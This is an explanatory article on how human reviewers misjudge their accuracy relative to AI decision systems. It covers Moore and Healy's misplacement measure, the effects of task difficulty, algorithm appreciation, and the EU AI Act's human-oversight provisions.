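# How human reviewers misjudge their ability relative to AI, and what that does to their override decisions

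## What it means for a reviewer to misjudge their standing against an AI

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions. Banks do so with credit applications, hospitals with scans and public agencies with benefit claims. A human reviewer can accept the recommendation or override it with their own decision. Whether an override helps depends on whether the reviewer or the AI was right. Reviewers seldom know that at the time, so they have to go by how good they think they are compared with the AI.

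Suppose a benefits officer is working on a claim for income support. The claimant has declared earnings of €900 a month, but tax records show €1,400, and the AI recommends refusal. The officer has read the same file and would grant the claim, because the larger figure seems to include wages from a job the claimant has since left. The office will either pay or refuse, so it must follow either the officer or the AI. In its TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives conflicting income records as an example of a case that a system should pass to a person.

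With enough time, the officer might settle the matter by telephoning the former employer or asking for payslips. But with forty other claims waiting, the officer will often have to choose on the evidence in hand. The choice should then depend on the officer's standing, which is how accurate the officer is compared with the AI on that kind of case. An officer who is less accurate than the AI over a year of claims may still be more accurate on claims that involve a recent change of job. This is more likely if the officer has private information, meaning facts about the case that the AI did not have.

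All this assumes that the officer has a view to compare with the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can form their own prediction about each case and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. If the person's own prediction is recorded, a researcher can compare the final decisions with the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. An officer who reads the recommendation before the file may never form a separate view, and then nobody can measure how good the officer's own judgement was.

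### Three errors that share the name "overconfidence"

A manager who sees an officer override too often may well call the officer overconfident. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (*Psychological Review*, 2008), Moore and Healy showed that researchers had used the word for three different errors.

Overestimation is believing that one's score is higher than it is. Moore and Healy's example is a student who thinks he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly when he got three. Overplacement is believing that one's standing against others is better than it is, as when a student thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a judgement is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a certain number, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed,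 such ranges contained the correct number less than half the time. People can also make the opposites of the first two errors, which are called underestimation and underplacement.

A reviewer deciding whether to override the AI is making a judgement of placement, which is how their ability compares with the AI's. Moore and Healy found that the literature on "overconfidence" had studied errors of placement least. They classified about 64% of the empirical studies under overestimation, 31% under overprecision and only 5% under overplacement, although a separate search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles.

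The usual way of measuring confidence also cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. About 74% of the studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of each answer, one item at a time, and someone who is too sure of an answer has also overestimated their performance on that item. Moore and Healy instead asked people to estimate their score over a whole set of questions. An office that asks its reviewers to rate their confidence claim by claim would face the same difficulty as the item-by-item studies.

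*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) shows that people can know their own score and still misjudge their rank. It reports all three errors for the same people, who classified videos in a test of how well they could recognise AI-generated material. On average, they underestimated their proportion of correct answers by only 0.6 of a percentage point, but placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high among the participants. Individual errors in placement varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 33 points. Participants' certainty about individual videos exceeded their accuracy by about one point, though that figure comes from item-by-item ratings and so has the weakness just described. Participants ranked themselves against other people, so the placement result is not evidence about how anyone ranks themselves against an AI.

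A reviewer can be overconfident about their own score and underconfident about their standing against the AI. Say the benefits officer decides 20 difficult claims and gets 9 right but believes they got 11, which is overestimation by 2. The AI gets 12 of the same claims right, and the officer believes it got 16. The officer therefore thinks they trail the AI by 5 claims when they trail it by 3, which is underplacement by 2. Moore and Healy found this combination of overestimation and underplacement among people who compared themselves with other people on hard quizzes. Overprecision is a separate error, in which people give ranges that are too narrow, whether their estimates tend to be too high or too low. The officer would be overprecise if they gave a 90% range for their score on each of ten such batches and the true score fell inside only six of those ranges.

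### How to measure misplacement

The calculation in the last example follows Moore and Healy's measure of overplacement. In their experiment the other party was a randomly selected earlier participant. With the AI in that role, the measure becomes:

misplacement = (estimate of own score − estimate of the AI's score) − (own actual score − the AI's actual score)

The first bracket is the lead the reviewer believes they have over the AI, and the second is their actual lead. A positive result means overplacement, and a negative one means underplacement. Subtracting the actual lead matters because a reviewer who claims to be better than the AI may be right.

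For the difficult claims, the result is (11 − 16) − (9 − 12) = −5 + 3 = −2. The second row gives invented scores for the same officer deciding 20 easy claims.

| Batch of 20 claims | Officer: believed / actual | AI: believed / actual | Error about own score | Error about the AI's score | Misplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 11 / 9 | 16 / 12 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Easy | 17 / 18 | 15 / 19 | −1 | −4 | +3 |

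On the easy claims, the officer underestimates their own score but still overplaces themselves, because they underestimate the AI's score by more. The size of the error does not show whether the officer has the two in the right order. They correctly believe the AI is better on the difficult claims, but on the easy claims they believe they are two ahead when they are one behind.

Misplacement also equals the reviewer's error about their own score minus their error about the AI's score. This is 2 − 4 for the difficult batch and −1 − (−4) for the easy one. A reviewer who knows their own score exactly can therefore still misplace themselves badly by misjudging the AI's score. If a reviewer overrates both scores by the same amount, the errors cancel and there is no misplacement.

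Moore and Healy's participants had to guess the score of a person drawn at random, about whom they knew almost nothing. An AI, by contrast, is a single system, and the organisation that runs it can look up its score on past cases, at least those where the right answer eventually became known. Percentile ranks like those in *Sure Enough to Share?* are of little use with only two parties, so the reviewer's standing has to be measured by the difference in scores. Both scores must also come from the same cases, so the AI's accuracy on all claims can't be compared with the officer's accuracy on disputed ones.

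### The four outcomes of a disagreement

Standing is measured by averages over many cases, but an officer decides each override separately. On the disputed claim, either the officer or the AI is right, and the officer either keeps their own answer or accepts the AI's, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer overrides the AI | Reviewer accepts the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer was right, AI was wrong | Helpful override | Missed override |
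| AI was right, reviewer was wrong | Harmful override | Correct acceptance |

If the claimant has left the second job, granting the claim is a helpful override and refusing it on the AI's recommendation is a missed one. If the claimant still works there, granting the claim is a harmful override and refusing it is a correct acceptance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions the same way but calls the helpful override correct self-reliance, the missed override over-reliance, the harmful override incorrect self-reliance and the correct acceptance correct AI reliance. The paper adds that when the person's first decision matches the AI's advice, the outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI, since they would have reached the same answer anyway. When there are more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can also both be wrong in different ways, and the table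 doesn't cover those cases.

Other authors use looser definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. An officer who accepts a mistaken refusal has over-relied by that definition, even if they would have refused the claim anyway. The officer has not missed an override, because their own answer was also wrong. The narrower definition suits the question of standing, because knowing who is more accurate could not have corrected a case that the officer and the AI both got wrong.

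A single harmful override does not show that a reviewer has overplaced themselves. Overriding improves accuracy on average when the reviewer's answer is more likely to be right than the AI's, but a reviewer who overrides only in those cases will still sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Showing misplacement requires comparing the reviewer's beliefs about how they perform relative to the AI with how both score over a series of cases.

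### What oversight rules assume

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes the reviewer's choice a safeguard. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much), and decide, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse the output. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and has no marked amendments.

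The warning covers only one direction of error. Article 14 contains nothing about reviewers who trust themselves too much, and nothing about how good the overseer's own judgement is, apart from a rule that two competent people must confirm a biometric identification. The power to override in any situation protects the claimant only if the officer can tell when to use it.

Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices. Public authorities that already have a high-risk system in service by the relevant date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. Late technical standards were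 one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated to October 2026.

Regulators have begun to doubt the assumptions behind such rules. The EDPS's TechDispatch lists several as flawed, including the beliefs that human operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that people and machines together work better than either alone. It draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. In the terms used above, the reviewer's standing is poor overall, but they are asked to find the cases where their judgment is better than the system's.

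The TechDispatch also describes operators who do not feel qualified enough to challenge a system that handles complex or specialised data. They may be underplacing themselves or judging their standing accurately, and only comparing their scores with the system's would show which. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS does not report how the radiologists ranked themselves against the AI, so this result does not establish underplacement either. They may have thought the AI was better at reading mammograms, or the suggestion may have changed what they noticed in the image.

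Reviewers sometimes fail to override an AI for reasons unrelated to how they judge their own ability. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, each with its own level of support, and client advisers could change the result. The EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser in these conditions could correctly judge their ability relative to the algorithm and still accept a wrong classification.

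The EDPS followed the briefing with a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which warns against treating human oversight as a "silver bullet". It recommends that institutions record and analyse all overrides and periodically test operators without the system's support. Comparing the test results with the system's on the same cases would give the reviewer's real lead or deficit, which is the second bracket of the misplacement measure. The checklist has no item on the first bracket, what operators believe about their own accuracy and the system's.

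Researchers disagree about what drives reviewers' beliefs about how they compare with AI. One view, which extends Moore and Healy's theory from human rivals to AI, is that reviewers rank themselves too high on easy cases and too low on hard ones. Another is that reviewers have a general belief about how good AI is and rank themselves by it, however difficult the case. A third is that reviewers give their own evidence too much weight regardless of how they rank themselves, and so may override too often even when they know that the AI is more accurate.

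## The view that task difficulty decides how reviewers rank themselves

The idea that reviewers rank themselves too high on easy cases and too low on hard ones comes from research in which people compared themselves with other people. Psychologists long concentrated on cases where people ranked themselves too high. Chambers and Windschitl, in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments* (2004), list studies in which people claimed to be better drivers, better leaders and fairer than others. Most explanations, they note, assumed a motive, such as protecting self-esteem. Such a motive cannot easily explain why people sometimes rank themselves too low. Moore and Healy cite a 2003 experiment in which participants, on average, put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at only 6%. Leaving ties aside, one of the two has to win, so the average should have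 been about 50%.

### Better than others at driving, worse at juggling

Kruger (1999) proposed in *Lake Wobegon be gone!* that people who compare themselves with others think mainly about their own skill and take too little account of everyone else's. Someone who finds driving easy concludes that they drive better than most people, forgetting that most people find it easy too. The same neglect leads someone who cannot juggle to rank themselves below average, even though few people can juggle.

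In the first of Kruger's studies, 37 students at Cornell University gave their percentile rank among their classmates for eight abilities. Unbiased answers would average about 50, the middle of the class. Kruger had classed four of the abilities as easy and four as difficult, based on how a separate group rated their own skill at each.

Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated Kruger's study with a larger sample. They preregistered it, putting their hypotheses and methods on record before collecting any data. They recruited 756 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 691. Of these, 240 ranked themselves on Kruger's original abilities, and the others on easier or harder versions. "Driving", for example, became either driving an automatic car at home or driving a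 manual car in a country where people drive on the opposite side of the road. "Juggling" became juggling two balls or four. The table gives the average percentile rank in each group.

| Ability | Students, 1999 | Online workers, original wording | Online workers, easy version | Online workers, difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 55.8 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 40.6 |
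| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 48.9 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 | 59.7 | 40.8 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 41.9 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 39.7 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 | 49.6 | 45.4 |

Both groups who saw the original wording ranked themselves above average on all four easy abilities, below average on chess, juggling and programming, and close to average on telling jokes. Korbmacher and colleagues also measured how far these rankings were from the 50th percentile, in standard deviations. For the easy abilities, the distance was about 0.90 in Kruger's study and between 0.54 and 1.18 in theirs. For chess, juggling and programming, it was about −1.44 in Kruger's study and between −0.32 and −0.65 in theirs. People seem to rank themselves too low on difficult tasks, but by less than Kruger found in 1999.

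The easier and harder versions are better evidence that difficulty itself matters, because chance decided who saw which. Average ranks for driving fell from 66 in the easy version to 41 in the difficult one, and those for cycling fell from 66 to 49. But saving 20% of one's income instead of 3% made almost no difference. The easy versions of chess, juggling and programming only brought people up to about average, and the difficult versions did not push their ranks below those for Kruger's wording. (The chess versions asked about winning against a computer in beginners' or advanced mode, but participants still ranked themselves against other people.)

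In the replication, a regression on the answers to the original wording found that a task's rated difficulty did not predict how people ranked themselves on it. This seems to count against the view, but the regression also controlled for people's ratings of their own ability. If a difficult task makes people rank themselves lower by making them feel unskilled, as Kruger proposed, difficulty should predict little once that feeling is held constant. Among those who saw the easier and harder versions, difficulty still had a small effect even with self-rated ability held constant.

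The replication also found that people who rated the original eight abilities as harder overall ranked themselves slightly higher, not lower. Difficulty therefore helps predict which kinds of task people will overplace themselves on, but not which people will do it. Neither study measured how well anyone could drive or juggle, so we can tell from the averages that some people misjudged their rank, but we can't identify them.

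### Neglecting other people or knowing less about them

Kruger's explanation, which researchers call differential weighting, rests partly on how closely people's rankings of themselves followed their ratings of their own ability. For driving, the regression weight was 0.89 for own ability and −0.25 for classmates' ability. It seems that someone who considered both equally would produce weights of about the same size with opposite signs. In two further studies, Kruger gave people either a very easy or a very difficult test and found similar errors, which grew when participants had to do another task at the same time.

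Moore and Small, in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (2007), pointed out a flaw in the argument from weights. Suppose every student in a class knows their own height and the class average, and correctly says how the two compare. Their own heights will account for all the variation in their answers, because the class average is the same for everyone. Someone who ran a regression on those answers would wrongly conclude that the students had ignored their classmates' heights.

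Differential weighting also doesn't explain how people arrive at their estimates of others. A researcher can ask people to estimate their own score and someone else's separately, then subtract one from the other. If people still estimate their own score as higher on easy tasks and lower on hard ones, differential weighting can't be the cause, because they never compared the two.

Moore and Small proposed instead that people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. A student who knew every answer on a test has good reason to think they did well. The test was probably easy, so others probably did well too, but the student can't be sure that they all knew every answer, and should guess that others scored somewhat lower. By the same reasoning, a student who knew none of the answers should guess that others scored somewhat higher.

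### How one piece of evidence produces two opposite errors

Moore and Healy turned this reasoning into a small model. It splits a person's score on a quiz into two parts, and adds a third for the person's impression of how they did:

score = S + L

signal = S + L + E

S is the average score on the quiz, which is high when the quiz is easy. L is the difference between this person's score and that average, due to skill or luck. The signal is the person's gut feeling about their score after finishing, and E is the error in that feeling. L and E both average zero.

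Suppose the person expects an average score of 5 out of 10 before the quiz. S, L and E each have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1, so the person considers each equally likely to depart from what they expect. After the quiz, they feel that they got 9, which is 4 more than expected. They can't tell whether the quiz was easy, they are good at it or their feeling is wrong. The best estimate divides the extra 4 points among the three explanations in proportion to their variances, so each gets a third, or 1.33.

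The person's own score consists of S and L, so they keep two of the three shares and estimate it at 5 + 1.33 + 1.33 = 7.67. They estimate another person's score at 5 + 1.33 = 6.33, keeping only the quiz's share, because one person's skill or luck is no guide to another's.

Written for any variances, both estimates are a weighted average of the prior expectation and the signal:

estimate = weight × prior expectation + (1 − weight) × signal

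For the person's own score, the weight on the prior expectation is vE / (vS + vL + vE), where vS, vL and vE are the three variances. Here it is one third. For someone else's score, the weight is (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE), or two thirds, so that estimate stays closer to 5. The formula printed in Moore and Healy's article for the person's own score uses the second weight, but their assumptions imply the first. Both weights predict errors in the same direction.

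The same reasoning applies in reverse to a hard quiz that leaves the person feeling they got only 1. The table assumes the feeling is correct in both cases and everyone else got the same score. It measures misplacement as before, by subtracting a person's actual lead from the lead they believe they have.

| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 9 | 1 |
| Actual score, for self and others | 9 | 1 |
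| Estimate of own score | 7.67 | 2.33 |
| Estimate of others' score | 6.33 | 3.67 |
| Error about own score | −1.33 | +1.33 |
| Misplacement | +1.33 | −1.33 |

On the easy quiz, people therefore underestimate their own score but overplace themselves, and on the hard quiz they do the reverse. In both cases, the misplacement equals the share they attributed to their own skill or luck, neither of which played a part in this example.

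"Easy" in this model means easier than expected. If the person had known in advance that the average would be 9, feeling that they had scored 9 would not have surprised them, and they would have made neither error. The model also implies that learning one's own score makes misplacement worse. A person who knows that they scored 9 no longer has to allow for their feeling being wrong, so they divide the surplus of 4 evenly between the quiz and themselves. They estimate that others scored 7 and overplace themselves by 2 instead of 1.33.

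The predicted pattern only requires that people's beliefs end up between what they expected and what they experienced, and that their beliefs about others move less than their beliefs about themselves. Moore and Healy do not claim that people do the calculation perfectly.

### The experiment with eighteen quizzes

To test the model, Moore and Healy needed actual scores as well as beliefs. They had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University each take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. The quizzes covered six topics, including history, sports and music, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. The order was random, except that every block of three quizzes contained one of each difficulty.

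Before each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant by assigning a probability to each possible score from 0 to 10. They repeated both estimates after finishing the quiz, before seeing the answers. Moore and Healy paid them for ranking highly and for predicting accurately, so students lost money by overrating themselves. The average student earned about $20 for 90 minutes. The table gives the results from the estimates made after the quiz.

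| Quizzes | Actual own score | Believed own score | Error about own score | Misplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

All four predicted errors appeared. Before the quizzes, the students expected the same average score, 5.36, both for themselves and for the other person, so the errors did not come from a general belief in their own superiority. Scores on the medium-difficulty quizzes were close to that expectation, and the students made almost no error of either kind on them.

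The errors on hard quizzes were much larger than those on easy ones. One reason is that scores on the hard quizzes were further from what the students had expected. Another, which Moore and Healy suggest, is that people usually know whether they have answered an easy question correctly, and so rely less on their expectations. Misplacement on the easy quizzes also varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 2.59 points and an average of 0.48, although part of that spread comes from the chance selection of the other participant. Many students must have underplaced themselves on easy quizzes, even though students overplaced themselves on average.

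Two further results support both the pattern and the explanation for it. First, students who were less certain about the other person's score tended to misjudge their relative standing more, ranking themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. Second, students used their own performance as evidence about the other person, but cautiously. For each extra point they scored, their estimate of their own score rose by 0.86 and their estimate of the other person's by 0.31. The rest of their estimate of the other person's score depended on what they had expected beforehand and on how easy the quiz was in general.

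Repetition made little difference. After every quiz the students learned both scores and their own rank, yet they underplaced themselves on hard quizzes by 1.46 points in the first block and 1.39 in the last. Overplacement on easy quizzes fell unevenly from 0.56 to 0.36, with no significant trend. Overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 to 0.63, but most of the drop came right after the first block, and the linear trend was not significant.

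Moore and Healy's theory predicted this. If people already make sensible use of limited information, practice leaves them little to correct. But the experiment's design also prevented one kind of learning, because the students could not know how hard the next quiz would be. A benefits officer can often see from the first page whether a claim is simple. The experiment doesn't show whether people with such warning would keep making the same errors.

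### What happens when people know more about the other person

If the pattern comes from a gap in information, it should change when people are given more information. Moore and Small tested this with a task that gives people little idea of how well they did. They asked 251 students to guess the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds of the true weight in the easy version, or within 4 pounds in the hard version. Some students then learned their own score, some learned the average score of 330 earlier participants, and some learned neither. All of them then estimated their own score and the average.

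Students who knew neither their own score nor the average placed themselves 1.02 points above others in the easy version and 0.16 points below them in the hard one, a difference of 1.18. The difference grew to 1.87 among those who knew only their own score and almost disappeared, at 0.02, among those who knew only the average. These results match what the model implies, and they mean that telling people how well they did can distort their view of how they compare with others.

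Students who knew only the average still placed themselves about half a point above it in both versions. Moore and Small suspect self-flattery, which is easiest when people know how others did but not how they did themselves. The information account explains why difficulty matters, but it does not rule out a general tendency to think well of oneself.

In their next experiment, Moore and Small asked 113 students to estimate two strangers' scores on the same quiz, after showing them only one stranger's unmarked answers. When the quiz was easy, students thought the stranger whose answers they had seen had done better than the other. When it was hard, they thought that stranger had done worse, but only slightly, probably because they often couldn't tell which answers were right. Neither vanity nor a preoccupation with oneself can explain this pattern, because the students were comparing two strangers.

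Lack of knowledge may also explain some of the neglect that Kruger described. In *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008) suggested that it is partly reasonable to give less weight to something one knows less about. They asked 35 students at New York University how often they did 40 activities compared with the typical student, on a scale from −4 to +4. The average answer was +1.23 for common activities that others can't observe, such as thinking about a loved one, and +0.65 for common activities that others can observe, such as wearing jeans. For rare activities, it was −0.91 whether others could observe them or not. Even for observable activities, the students' answers followed their ratings of themselves far more closely than their ratings of the typical student.

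The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the dispute is over how much each explains. When people estimate two scores separately, only the information account explains why the estimates differ. When people compare themselves with others directly, they may also neglect what they know about the others. The evidence for this neglect is strongest when the question is vague.

### How much of the pattern comes from the question

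Many studies have asked people to rate themselves on a scale from "well below average" to "well above average". Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, argued that people answering such questions confuse doing well with doing better than others. Someone who got nine out of ten might choose "above average" to report a good score, even if everyone else also got nine.

Moore gave 139 students an easy or a hard quiz and then measured in four ways how they thought they compared with others. The quiz's difficulty explained 29% of the variation in answers on a verbal scale, 17% in the difference between students' estimates of their own score and an opponent's, 14% in the percentile ranks they gave themselves, and 10% in the amounts they bet on beating the opponent. A vague question can thus make the effect look about twice as large as a precise one does. But the effect was still present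 with precise questions. On average, students placed themselves at the 59th percentile and bet $1.64 out of $3 after the easy quiz, compared with the 40th percentile and $1.01 after the hard one.

In another of Moore's experiments, 114 people saw the scores of two quiz takers and rated each against the other. The scores were 8 and 9 on an easy quiz, or 1 and 2 on a hard one. Because one person's lead is the other's deficit, the two ratings should average 4, the midpoint of the scale. On a scale with verbal labels, the average was 4.27 for the easy quiz and 3.96 for the hard one. On a scale marked in points, the averages were 4.03 and 3.97, and the difference was no longer significant, so people hardly made the error when they had both scores and a precise question.

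This fits the information account, because these participants had nothing left to guess. One result from the first of these experiments fits it less well. Some of the students saw ten other people's scores before answering, but difficulty influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest of the students. Moore thought the feedback was too weak to have an effect, but the result conflicts with what Moore and Small found when they told people the average.

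Moore and Healy compared estimates in points with actual scores, so their results do not depend on verbal scales. Kruger and the replication asked for percentile ranks, which are also precise, though people may disagree about what counts as good driving. An employer who asks reviewers whether they are "better than the AI", instead of asking them to estimate both scores, would risk the confusion that Moore described.

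### Reasonable guesses that are still wrong

Moore and Small stress that people can arrive at these errors through sensible reasoning. Under the model's assumptions, someone who feels that they got 9 and knows nothing else can't do better than to guess that other people got 6.33. Some readers may conclude that this isn't a bias.

However, sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong belief. A person who takes many quizzes and rightly expects an average score of 5 will guess others' scores too low on the easy quizzes and too high on the hard ones, though the errors cancel out over the whole series. Similarly, an officer could be right about their standing over a year of claims and still be wrong about it on most of the easy claims and most of the hard ones.

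Moore and Small call the effects biases and suggest they could lead too many people to start businesses in trades that look easy, such as restaurants and bars. But if the error comes from reasonable inference, urging people to be more modest or more confident is unlikely to correct it, because they need information about how the other party performed.

### Putting an AI in the other person's place

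Everyone in these experiments compared themselves with other people, or other people with each other, so applying the results to reviewers of AI is an inference. It treats the AI as the other quiz taker and a batch of claims as the quiz. An officer who finds a batch easy would reason that the AI probably got most of it right too, though perhaps slightly less. With the numbers used above, an officer who feels that they got 9 out of 10 easy claims right would estimate their own score at 7.67 and the AI's at 6.33. After a hard batch, the estimates would be 2.33 and 3.67. If the officer and the AI actually did equally well on each batch, the officer overplaces themselves on the easy claims and underplaces themselves on the hard ones.

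This assumes that reviewers infer the AI's performance from their own because they have little other information, and that they start with the same expectation of the AI as of themselves, as the students did with a fellow student. Many people already have opinions about AI, which could change the result. Suppose the officer expects the AI to get 8 out of 10 before seeing any claims, then adjusts that figure by the same 1.33 points. The officer now estimates 9.33 for the AI on the easy batch and 6.67 on the hard one. If the officer and the AI both actually get 9 on the easy batch and 1 on the hard one, the officer underplaces themselves on both, by 1.67 and 4.33 points. Underplacement is still worse on hard claims, but the predicted overplacement on easy ones disappears.

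A reviewer who knows the AI's record but not their own would resemble the students who had seen only one stranger's answers. The theory predicts the opposite pattern for this reviewer, who would believe that the AI is ahead on easy cases and behind on hard ones.

The prediction also depends on whether the officer and the AI find the same claims hard. That was a safe assumption for trivia quizzes, because when one student gets a question wrong, most of the others usually do too. It may not hold between an officer and an AI. Imagine ten claims that each involve hundreds of small payments from several employers. The officer gets 1 right and the AI gets 9. If the officer judges the AI by their own experience, they will estimate 2.33 for themselves and 3.67 for the AI, and so believe they are 1.33 behind when they are 8 behind. They would overplace themselves by 6.67 on claims they know to be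 hard, where the theory predicts underplacement.

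## The view that a general belief about AI decides how reviewers rank themselves

A reviewer who already has a firm opinion of AI may pay little attention to how difficult a case is. A benefits officer who thinks AI is good at assessing claims may assume it is good at assessing all of them, while one who thinks AI is unreliable may distrust it even on the simplest. Such an opinion may be the best information the officer has, because they often can't see how the AI reaches its recommendations and may never learn which were right. People also hold on to these opinions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

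### Errors in the same direction on easy and hard cases

Moore and Healy's theory predicts opposite errors on easy and hard cases. If reviewers instead rank themselves by a general belief about AI, the direction of their error should depend on that belief and be the same for easy and hard cases.

Suppose two officers each get 17 of 20 easy claims right, and the AI gets 18. On 20 hard claims, each officer gets 11 right and the AI gets 12. The first officer admires AI and believes it outperforms them by 5 claims on any batch. The second is sceptical of AI and believes they outperform it by 2 claims on any batch.

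| | Believed lead over the AI | Actual lead | Misplacement on easy claims | Misplacement on hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admirer | −5 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Sceptic | +2 | −1 | +3 | +3 |

On both easy and hard claims, reviewers who admire AI would tend to accept its recommendation even when their own answer was right. Sceptics would tend to override the AI even when it was right, on both kinds of claim. An employer could test this by asking reviewers what they think of AI before they start, then measuring how they misjudge their ability relative to the AI on easy and hard batches separately. If the view is right, their opinions should predict whether they overrate or underrate themselves, regardless of the batch's difficulty.

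The prediction assumes the AI's actual lead is about the same on every kind of case. If the AI were 8 claims ahead on the hard batch, the admirer, who believes it is 5 ahead, would overplace themselves there by 3.

Errors in one direction also don't rule out an effect of difficulty. In the earlier example of an officer who expected the AI to get 8 out of 10, Moore and Healy's model produced underplacement on both batches, but much more on the hard one. If only the general belief matters, the size of the error should stay roughly constant, as well as its direction.

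### Identical advice from an algorithm and from people

Psychologists studied opinions about algorithms well before the current generation of AI. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only calculated that average.

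The researchers measured each participant's weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who changes their guess from 143 to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards it, a weight of 0.45. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm averaged 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from people. They also gained more confidence in their answers after advice from the algorithm. People preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction too, although researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

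In these experiments, the alternative to the algorithm was advice from someone else. A reviewer instead has to choose between the AI's answer and their own, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people faced that choice. Professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

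Trained reviewers may have more in common with those professionals than with the lay participants. But someone who gives little weight to an algorithm's advice doesn't necessarily have a low opinion of algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that people generally give too little weight to advice from other people as well, so the professionals may trust themselves too much. Underrating the algorithm and overrating oneself can both produce misplacement, and the weight a person gives to advice isn't enough to tell which error they are making.

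*Algorithm appreciation* seems to contradict an earlier and better-known set of experiments, but the two are compatible if people start with a favourable opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see one fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, while they were more forgiving of human mistakes. Other researchers have cited this as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but Logg and colleagues note that participants in the control groups chose the algorithm more often than they chose themselves or another person.

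### Identical answers that seem more confident when a machine gives them

A favourable opinion of AI can also influence how people interpret its individual answers. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which people judged how confident another agent was in its choices. In the first, 113 participants watched what they believed was either another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same formulas generated the choices and response times of both, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7, on a scale from 0 to 100.

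Difficulty affected ratings of the robot less than ratings of the other person. With each step that made the pattern easier to see, participants rated the other person's confidence 0.78 points higher and the robot's 0.43 points higher. This is roughly what we would expect if people rely more on reputation when judging a machine and more on the specific case when judging a person.

In another experiment, Colombatto and Fleming varied the algorithms' reputations. Participants first saw two algorithms perform, one with 79% accuracy and the other with 54%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate and stopped showing which answers were correct. Participants still thought the algorithm with the better record was more confident. Since the researchers chose which algorithm got which record, this is good evidence that prior beliefs cause the difference in perceived confidence.

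Colombatto and Fleming also ran an experiment that more closely resembles a reviewer's decision. Participants made their own choice, saw conflicting advice and could then switch. They switched more often when they believed the advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person, although both sources were equally accurate.

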